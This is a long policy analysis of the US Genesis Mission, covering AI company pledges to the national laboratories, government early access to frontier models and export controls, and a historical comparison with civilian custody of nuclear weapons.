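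Anthropic's wording is cautious, though. The company says it "seeks to provide" these things and describes the next stage of the partnership as "potential future arrangements." It gives no price, start date or minimum period of service, and doesn't mention models it hasn't released.

Google came closest to offering early access. Google Cloud announced an "accelerated access program" for all 17 laboratories, in addition to its Gemini for Government service. The phrase suggests that the laboratories would get some tools before ordinary customers. The program started with AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model that generate and refine research hypotheses, and Google planned to add other frontier tools in 2026.

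But an early look at a product is much less than access to everything the company has. Google chooses which tools to include and when, and it supplies them through its own commercial cloud. To act as a counterweight to company insiders, the laboratories would need a promise of access to new Gemini models while only Google's staff are using them, and Google has not made that promise.

OpenAI signed a memorandum too, and in October 2026 it pledged $200 million in AI tools and computing credits. The dollar figure doesn't show which models are included or how soon after release the laboratories would get them. The separate agreement for Venado covers OpenAI's reasoning models, but it predates the Genesis Mission.

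xAI's place in the program is the least clear. It signed the memorandum, and an early version of its Grok 3 model was available through Berkeley's portal. That access went through xAI's own service, and nothing on the portal's page connects it to Genesis. So a laboratory could use Grok as an ordinary customer, but the memorandum didn't commit xAI to anything more specific that the public can check.

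For most researchers, the practical gain from all four companies is convenience. They can try several current models through one system and pay for them with donated credits. A scientist who previously had no budget for AI may benefit a good deal, but the companies still decide how much less access that scientist has than someone inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The consortium and its pledges

DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organize the partners. Its working groups cover subjects such as computing, cloud infrastructure and robotics. TechWerx, a partnership organization that belongs to the research institute RTI International, administers the consortium for DOE.

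By July the consortium had all 17 laboratories, five of the NNSA's plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Their commitments totaled more than $800 million. Gil put the number of participating organizations at around 70 in November, up from about 40 in July.

The largest increase in pledges came on 8 October, when eleven partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic, Google and six others pledged the remaining $700 million. By November the total from industry was $2.5 billion.

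These sums are hard to compare with a cash grant because companies usually value credits at the price a customer would pay, which can be well above the cost of providing the service. The two chipmakers account for more than 60% of October's total. Pledged computing power is valuable to scientists, but they get a better model only if a developer supplies one.

### Who won the awards

DOE announced the first $320 million for Genesis in December 2025, mostly for projects at the laboratories, and said it would use the money to start building the platform. The $293 million call for proposals followed in March 2026. Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the call drew the largest response in DOE's history, about two and a half times that of the next largest.

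In July, DOE selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies also take part in many projects they don't lead. The 342 institutions involved include 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 laboratories. Large teams had to include a private partner to be eligible.

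Most of the July winners were small Phase I teams. Most of the larger Phase II awards came in October, when DOE added 12 of them, worth $159 million, and six more Phase I projects. The projects include a computer replica of a fusion machine, a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and software to design and run particle accelerators. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's current name for any kind of AI, not for a new and more powerful system.

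The published figures don't quite match. The July and October announcements list 296 projects in total, while DOE counts 297. FedScoop reported in July that DOE had allocated $250 million of the $293 million. October's awards would bring the total to $409 million, so either DOE added money or the figures cover different years. Selection in July didn't guarantee payment, because DOE could still cancel an award during negotiations.

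### From energy research to the whole government

The program began at DOE, but 20 federal agencies had joined by the July summit, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The White House said that day that "more than 15" had joined. The agencies committed over $5 billion, and the list of challenges grew from 26 to 33.

Many of the additions are civilian. The Department of Health and Human Services will supply data for research on childhood cancer, and NASA will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft. The National Science Foundation is spending over $400 million on 20 test beds for experiments and another $100 million on datasets that AI can use.

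The Department of Defense also expected to commit over $200 million to the mission in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year. Together these commitments would be around 30% of the $5 billion total, if that total covers the same period. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said it was particularly interested in quantum technology and digital twins, which are detailed computer replicas of physical systems.

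Three of the 18 challenges in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) involve the NNSA directly. In one, it will work with the Department of Defense on AI agents that speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. Another concerns materials for the nuclear arsenal, and the third is to trace nuclear material or bomb debris to its source. The same program supports cancer research and weapons design, and both civilian and defense agencies will use the platform that DOE built.

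### New machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge

Gil has been outspoken about a gap in the government's computing power for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. DOE had started to address the gap in October 2025, a month before the executive order, by announcing four supercomputers for its science laboratories, with private companies paying much of the cost.

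Nvidia and Oracle are DOE's partners for Equinox and Solstice, two machines at Argonne. Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice is to have 100,000. AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are the main partners at Oak Ridge. DOE planned to start up the Lux machine there in early 2026 and to receive a larger one, Discovery, in 2028. AMD put the public and private investment at Oak Ridge at about $1 billion.

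DOE usually buys its supercomputers and decides which scientists may use them. Under the new terms, a DOE official told Reuters, the department would instead host the Oak Ridge machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. DOE also described the Argonne deal as a public-private partnership with industry investment. This lets DOE get large machines sooner than its own budget would allow, but it has to give up part of their capacity. The announcements didn't include the size of the companies' share.

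Solstice, with 100,000 GPUs, would have room for at least ten thousand copies of a model with a trillion weights, since each copy would take about ten of Venado's superchips. That would largely answer the objection that a laboratory can't run a model on anything like a company's scale. But DOE would need the model's weights and most of the machine's time, and the partners promised neither when they announced the partnerships.

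### Are there any results yet?

DOE's July and October announcements include many targets. The largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to Prometheus, a project at Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). A team at the University of California San Diego plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger.

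Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but DOE's announcement includes no measurements to support this. It is too early to expect many, because Phase I projects run for nine months and teams that DOE selected in July won't finish until spring 2027 at the earliest.

The goal of doubling scientific productivity will be harder to judge, because there is no agreed measure of it. More papers or faster simulations could count as progress without producing better reactors or medicines. In October, DOE announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support this goal, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The executive order also requires an annual report to the president on measurable advances, with the first due on 24 November 2026, but it doesn't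 require the report to be published.

### Does Genesis take money from other science?

The executive order provided no funding (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*), so DOE had to pay for the early work from funds it already had. According to IFP, a think tank, most of the money came from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. A 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian AI research at DOE and $115 million for the NNSA.

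Some researchers fear that this leaves less money for everything else. Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, wrote that DOE was moving nearly 10% of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget to Genesis grants. His article is on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, and its numbers don't support a shift that large. Ten percent would be about $840 million, while the $293 million funding call is about 3.5% of the budget. Other Genesis spending could make up some of the difference, but part of that spending was funded by the 2025 law.

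In an interview published on 20 November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A few days later he told FedScoop that the program was "limited by funding" and needed more money from Congress (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

Both sides may be partly right. Fusion research loses no money if the Office of Science pays a fusion team that it would have funded anyway and the team now uses AI. But if the office pays for a new AI project out of the same fixed budget, it takes money from another project. IFP's account suggests that some Genesis spending is of the first kind, but a single total for the program can't show how much.

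The wider budget makes the worry more reasonable. Kratsios said on the day of the July summit that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research and shouldn't replace the work of other agencies. Donated computing credits can't pay for most of what those agencies do, such as employing graduate students or running a telescope.

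The administration requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow roughly $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Gil wants a law making the program permanent so that it could outlast the administration that created it. As of early December 2026, DOE and the laboratories were running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

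## Who in the US government sees new models first, and where do the laboratories stand?

The companies in the Genesis Mission mostly offer the laboratories products that other large customers can buy. Some other parts of the government see models sooner. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had agreements to test models from five developers before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was already using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public.

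This section distinguishes three levels of access. A released model is available to any customer who pays for it. Early access means using a model before its general release, while the developer is still testing it or has offered it only to a few chosen partners. Only the developer's staff use an internal-only model, and the developer may never release it.

An agency that waits for a model's release gets it at the same time as the public, after the company's staff have already had it for some time. Early access shortens that lag but doesn't remove it, because the staff still had the model first and may already be working with its successor. Outsiders would have the same access as staff only if they could also use the company's internal-only models.

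### How long did Los Alamos wait for o3?

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced 134 days later, on 28 August, that the model was running on Venado. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement, on 7 August.

OpenAI's staff had a much longer head start. The company announced test results for an early version of o3 on 20 December 2024, so its researchers had worked with some form of the model for at least 251 days before Los Alamos's announcement.

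OpenAI staff delivered the weights to the laboratory in May, between 15 and 45 days after the public release, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have caused most of the 134-day delay. The wait for first use may have been shorter, since Vox reported that scientists were using o3 on Venado before the machine moved to the classified network.

A hosting agreement doesn't by itself bring early access. OpenAI and Los Alamos announced theirs 76 days before o3 came out, when OpenAI already had the model, but the laboratory still received it after the public did. One installation can't establish a typical delay, though. This was the first of its kind, and the next delivery to the same machine could be faster.

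Agencies that use a company's cloud service also tend to wait, though perhaps not as long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026. Federal customers got it in August, through a version of the service that had passed the government's security review for cloud software, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

### The Commerce Department's testers

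The main civilian channel for early access is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

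CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none at all. This lets testers see what a model can do when it isn't trained or filtered to refuse, which an ordinary customer can't easily do. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments and research after a model's release.

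CAISI gets early access, but for a narrow purpose. Its staff can learn that a model is dangerously good at hacking and tell the developer or other officials. The announcement doesn't mention any use beyond evaluation and research, such as searching the country's software for flaws on a large scale. So CAISI can warn people about the strongest models, but that is only part of what a counterweight to company insiders would do.

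Even the warnings may not reach the public. The June 2026 *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office cites reports that CAISI was directed to stop publishing its findings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the current administration's directives.

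The laboratories can take part in this testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests. When the Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, the first members included DOE and ten of its laboratories. Laboratory scientists may well have handled unreleased models, although NIST's announcement does not list the current members or the people who took part in any test.

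DOE has also tested models directly with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The testing began after Anthropic released the model in March 2024.

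### Which agencies had access to Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The company did not release it to the public but gave access to around 40 organizations, most of which used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic named only 12 of them. The NSA was among the others, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and one source said the model's use was spreading within the Department of Defense. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

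By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks. It was also assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One.

Civilian agencies had to wait for access. In April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote to several departments about "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". According to the Miami Herald, the recipients included the departments of Defense, the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, and several others it doesn't name.

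The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks, so it had the clearest defensive need for Mythos, but it was not part of the first rollout. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), the agency received full access in June, when the White House had still not set clear rules for how to use the model. The press had reported about two months earlier that the NSA had Mythos.

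None of these accounts lists DOE, the NNSA or a national laboratory as a user of Mythos, and there is no public confirmation that any laboratory got the model in the spring. This is only weak evidence that they were left out, because Anthropic withheld the names of more than two thirds of the first organizations, and the weapons laboratories would have good reason to keep quiet.

### The two weeks without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

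Anthropic followed the preview with two models that had the same underlying capabilities. Mythos 5 was for vetted organizations, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on both. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards ("jailbreaking").

The controls banned use by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the ban would have covered some of Anthropic's employees and that the company responded by suspending both models for all users. A laboratory with many foreign scientists would have had the same difficulty.

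Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute because Anthropic withdrew the model from everybody. The ban itself presumably didn't apply to NSA staff, because they are US citizens. CISA was using the older Mythos Preview, which was not one of the two restricted models.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. The institutions included government agencies and large companies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Four days later Anthropic announced that officials had eased the controls on Fable 5 too. It also promised to give federal authorities future frontier models before release to review and test for weaknesses.

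For those two weeks, Commerce Department officials had more say over who could use Mythos 5 than the agencies that relied on it.

### What the June executive order gives DOE

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before the export controls. The order creates a two-stage procedure for early access.

In the first stage, officials develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

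In the second stage, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use protect the developer while the government has the model.

If a company plans to give a covered model to banks and software firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. A laboratory that waited as long after the public release as Los Alamos did for o3 would get the model more than six months after the first agencies. The order does not require laboratories to wait that long, but it does not shorten the wait either.

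Only the second stage, in which a developer hands over its model, is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, said, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, that a company that declines to hand over its model may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts.

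The order never names DOE. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of both stages and has them consult the Commerce Department, among others. The same three bodies also run a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs.

DOE can still take part in two ways. The officials in charge must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", and CISA must help agencies obtain cybersecurity tools, which can include covered frontier models. The developer also gives access to "the Federal Government", so the order doesn't bar the laboratories from using a model provided this way. But they can't insist on it, because another agency has to decide that their participation is appropriate.

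The threshold is another problem for the laboratories because it depends only on hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that was far better than its predecessors at designing materials or pathogens but no better at attacking computers, even though laboratory scientists would be among the best people to examine it. This gap may be small in practice, since general-purpose models have tended to improve at many technical subjects together.

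### A second directive that does mention DOE

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, is more favorable to the department. It directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay". It defines those agencies to include any with a national security role, so the NNSA would almost certainly qualify.

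The memorandum directs the secretary of energy to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, help plan secure computing centers and work with companies to protect their models from theft. The secretaries of energy and defense, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA must also jointly start "joint AI data and model exchanges" within 120 days, or by October 2026.

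If the NSA had a new model on a classified network, the exchanges might let a laboratory such as Livermore use it without a separate deal with the developer. But the memorandum doesn't specify which models agencies must share, and a developer could forbid sharing in its license. The exchanges are for national security missions, so they would help weapons designers sooner than chemists doing open research at Argonne.

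The memorandum also orders the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing rules to close the gap "between what is available to the public and to our national security workforce". Closing that gap would give government users the same models as the public, but the developers' own staff would still have newer ones.

### How the framework works in practice

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework that the June order called for. On 4 August the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, and decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders don't know which models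 it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

The White House told developers that the testing program would leave out open-weight models. Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models". He wouldn't say which companies were taking part or whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean anything from an account on a company's service to a copy inside a government network, and that his remarks didn't establish that the program was fully running.

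On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether companies may share models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories are prominent in the framework or absent from it.

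The government seems to have more influence over early access than the order's text gives it. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said later that month that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organizations that get their cybersecurity models early. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

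The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic made it risky for any company to refuse such a request. The think tank often criticizes the president, but OpenAI itself disclosed the request about GPT-5.6. The article also describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, though the framework's secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

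If officials do approve the partner lists, they could add Argonne or Livermore at any time without a new law, and could remove them just as easily.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the civilian science ministry, tests frontier models before release, also under voluntary arrangements. Axios reported that British counterparts of the NSA said they got access to Mythos through the institute. Under the American order, by contrast, an intelligence chief decides which models are covered, and civilian scientists depend on an invitation.

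### Does anyone in government see internal-only models?

A newer agreement goes further on the companies' internal practices, but apparently not on government access. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

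The audits might look at how a company uses its internal-only models, depending on their terms. But the accord isn't known to let any agency use a model.

The known arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | When the government gets the model | Known role of the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at Livermore | After release | Users |
| o3 on Venado | After release, by up to 134 days | Host and users |
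| Google's accelerated access program | Possibly before ordinary customers, for tools Google selects | Users |
| Mythos Preview for selected organizations | Without a general release | None confirmed |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Often before release | Probably expert testers |
| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Not named |
| September 2026 accord | No known access | None |

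CAISI comes closest to seeing internal-only models, since some of the models it had tested by May were still unreleased. But an unreleased model may be a few weeks from launch, or its developer may already have given it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The government hasn't disclosed any standing right to examine models that a company uses only internally.

The June order allows a developer to ask whether a model still "under development" is covered, so the NSA could learn of a powerful model well before its launch. But the access period counts back from the date the company plans to give the model to trusted partners. If Anthropic or OpenAI decided to keep its next models in-house, as some of their employees want, there would be no such date, and the order would give the government no set time to expect access.

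## How civilian are the national laboratories?

The national laboratories are civilian in the sense that they belong to a civilian department, and universities and companies employ most of their staff. But nuclear weapons work accounts for about 85% of DOE funding at the three largest laboratories, and the department has its own intelligence office.

Civilian leadership doesn't show how civilian the laboratories are, because the Department of Defense also has a civilian head. The 1947 law that created the post of secretary of defense barred anyone who had been an active-duty officer in the previous ten years. A better test is whether the laboratories can keep a powerful technology at some distance from the armed forces and the president. The United States tried this once before, when Congress put a civilian commission in charge of the atomic bomb.

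### Why Congress gave the bomb to civilians

The Army ran the wartime bomb project, and many officials expected the military to stay in charge. In May 1945, members of an advisory committee were already drafting a law that would let the military keep shaping atomic research with little outside oversight, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The May-Johnson bill, which Congress considered that fall, would have allowed serving officers to sit on the governing board and hold the two top administrative jobs.

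Congress rejected it in favor of a bill by Senator Brien McMahon. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, objected to leaving the weapons in civilian hands, but the Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman signed it on 1 August.

The Atomic Energy Act gave the development, manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five full-time civilian members. But the military had a liaison committee, and the head of the AEC's weapons division had to be an officer. Under an exception that later proved decisive, the president could "from time to time" direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains, and he didn't have to ask Congress.

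The generals soon asked him to use it. They argued that whoever had to drop the bomb should also look after it and become familiar with it, and that divided authority was dangerous in a war. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. In April 1947 the United States had parts for about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

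The two sides met Truman on 21 July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. David Lilienthal, who chaired the AEC, a civilian agency, wrote in his diary that the secretary of the Army had complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy was going to weapons. The National Security Archive has published the diary.

Truman refused the request. In a public statement three days later (Truman Library, 1948), he called custody of atomic weapons one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities". But Secretary of Defense James Forrestal said Truman had privately told him that he might reconsider the question, perhaps after the fall elections.

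### How the armed forces got the weapons

By 1950 soldiers were already doing most of the work of inspecting, maintaining and guarding the bombs, under the supervision of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). At one storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had 11 people and the military about 500.

The Korean War began that June. Over the summer Truman let the military keep bomb casings and other non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The nuclear cores stayed in the United States with the AEC, ready to follow by air.

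On 6 April 1951 Truman approved the transfer of a small number of cores as well. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had heard about the military's request and called the White House, but Truman had made up his mind before they met. The Air Force had the cores on Guam by late June. In September 1952 Truman agreed in principle that the military should hold all weapons kept abroad and as many at home as it needed to be ready for war.

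Eisenhower went much further. In June 1953 he approved giving the military enough cores to match the non-nuclear parts already deployed at sea and on bases under full US control. But in 1955 he kept the largest weapons, above 600 kilotons (roughly 40 times the Hiroshima bomb), under the AEC even when they were on military bases and ships, so the AEC had to post civilian custodians beside them. The Pentagon complained that a civilian on a warship, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy that the ship carried nuclear weapons. A 1956 compromise made ships' captains and base commanders the AEC's custodians, so the officers who might have to use the weapons also guarded them on the AEC's behalf.

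The AEC gave its own version of events in a paper for the Kennedy White House, which includes the heading "Breakdown of AEC Custody". Sam Belk, a staff member, passed the paper on with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, in which he complained that it made its case poorly. The shares below come from the AEC paper, the Pentagon's history and historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012).

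| Date | Event | Share of the stockpile in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman refuses to transfer custody | None, apart from short loans for training |
| January 1953 | Eisenhower takes office | A few dozen of about 1,000 weapons |
| October 1954 | The military has asked for more weapons | About half, if the president agreed |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers all weapons at military bases and on ships, including the largest | About 82% |
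| 1961 | Eisenhower leaves office | About 90% |
| Fiscal year 1966 | A new plan leaves the AEC at most 1,800 weapons | About 94% |
| March 1967 | The AEC and the Pentagon sign a new agreement | All finished weapons |

The AEC itself proposed the last transfer in a July 1966 letter from its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, to the Pentagon. The commission had concluded that guarding so few weapons served no practical purpose. Giving them up would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

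### Why didn't civilian custody last?

The Pentagon's history emphasizes speed most. By the 1960s many warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time to decide had shrunk from hours to minutes. Requiring a civilian custodian to hand over a part before launch would have made the weapons a weaker deterrent.

Wellerstein accepts that the strategic situation mattered but adds two other causes. Lilienthal had fought for custody because he believed an agency's early habits would fix its later powers, and his successors fought less hard. Weapon designs also changed. Early bombs had a removable core that civilians could store separately, while later ones were sealed. Wellerstein doesn't think technology forced the outcome, since designers could have kept the core separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

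He found that presidents ended it through a long series of small decisions, each with a reasonable military purpose. The 1946 act already gave them the power to make these decisions, because Congress had written a principle into law and left the president to apply it.

The AEC's technical argument also became weaker. Bradbury had said that only experts could look after the bombs, which was a strong argument in 1948, but by 1950 trained soldiers were doing the job. The argument that the laboratories should host AI models because of their expertise will probably weaken too, since models are getting easier to run.

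Civilian custody may still have been worth having. Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm for the bomb in the early years, and he suspects that a more casual attitude could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. That is a guess about events that didn't happen, but it suggests that a temporary arrangement can be valuable while a technology is new and nobody has settled how to use it. However, the AEC did little to limit the size of the arsenal, which grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000 during Eisenhower's presidency.

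### How far the parallel holds for AI models

The Department of Defense could receive a copy of a model's weights while Argonne kept its own, whereas a bomb core sent to Guam was no longer in an AEC vault. If hosting is meant to keep a company's insiders from being the only people with a capability, the laboratory's copy would still serve that purpose after the military got one.

For the same reason, a laboratory is useless as a gatekeeper. The AEC had physical custody of nuclear weapons, so for a few years the Air Force couldn't have used one without civilian cooperation. A laboratory can't restrain a military that has its own copy of the model or its own contract with the developer. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House already directed DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models.

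Unlike model weights, computers can't be copied, so a dispute over custody of AI may be about the computers. When Venado moved to a classified network, civilian projects lost access to it. Officials could also cut off civilian projects at a science laboratory by reassigning its computing time. The laboratory would keep the weights but have little to run them on.

The arguments from speed and familiarity also apply well to AI models. Attacks on computer networks can unfold in minutes, and a military commander could reasonably say there is no time to send a request through a civilian laboratory. People also learn what a model can do by using it. Both are good reasons for the military to have its own access, and unlike with bombs, it can have that access without taking it away from anyone else.

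Ownership is the largest difference between the early atomic program and frontier AI. In 1948 Truman said that private enterprise had to be restrained and public ownership of atomic energy maintained until people understood the technology better. By law, the government, through the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the fissile material and the plants that made it. The government owns no frontier model, so a laboratory today has to get one from a company.

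The AEC's experience at site Baker shows the risk of hosting in name only. By 1951, at least one person at the AEC had concluded that the agency's custody was "an empty concept". A laboratory could be in a similar position if it formally held a model but relied on the developer's engineers to run it.

### What the laboratories' money pays for

Congress created the NNSA after a 1999 scandal over suspected Chinese spying at Los Alamos. The agency's staff and contractors answer to its administrator and to the secretary of energy, but not to other DOE officials. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who manages the Genesis Mission, therefore has no direct authority over Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia.

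The NNSA accounts for about 52% of DOE's budget for fiscal 2026 and would account for 61% under the 2027 request, according to figures in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The split is much more uneven at individual laboratories. The percentages below are calculated from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). Nonproliferation means work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, and here includes nuclear counterterrorism.

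| Laboratory | DOE funding, fiscal 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Nonproliferation | Office of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $5.13 billion | 85% | 7% | 2% |
| Sandia | $3.21 billion | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Lawrence Livermore | $2.65 billion | 87% | 9% | 2% |
| Oak Ridge | $2.21 billion | 3.5% | 9% | 56% |
| Argonne | $0.91 billion | 1.4% | 5% | 76% |

The weapons column includes some research with wider scientific value. At Livermore, nearly a quarter of the weapons money is for laser fusion, which helps weapons designers but also interests physicists who hope to use it to generate electricity. The other laboratories are not entirely free of weapons work either. Most of Oak Ridge's weapons money is for a program that supplies tritium and nuclear fuel for defense. Even the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mainly on fossil fuels, gets about 8% of its DOE funding from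 the weapons account.

The 2027 budget request would widen the gap. The weapons share at Los Alamos would rise to 89%, and its Office of Science funding would fall by about half, to $43 million. Argonne's weapons share would double, but to only 3%.

### Work for the Pentagon and the spy agencies

DOE's tables leave out work that other agencies pay for, which is a large omission for Sandia. The laboratory received about $1.6 billion of its $5.8 billion for fiscal 2025, or 28%, from outside DOE, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Numbers 2025* (2026). Including this money lowers the DOE nuclear weapons program's share of funding to 59%, but it hardly makes the laboratory more civilian. In a presentation to New Mexico legislators, Sandia listed the Air Force, Army, Navy, Missile Defense Agency and intelligence community among its customers, along with the Department of Homeland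 Security and some private customers.

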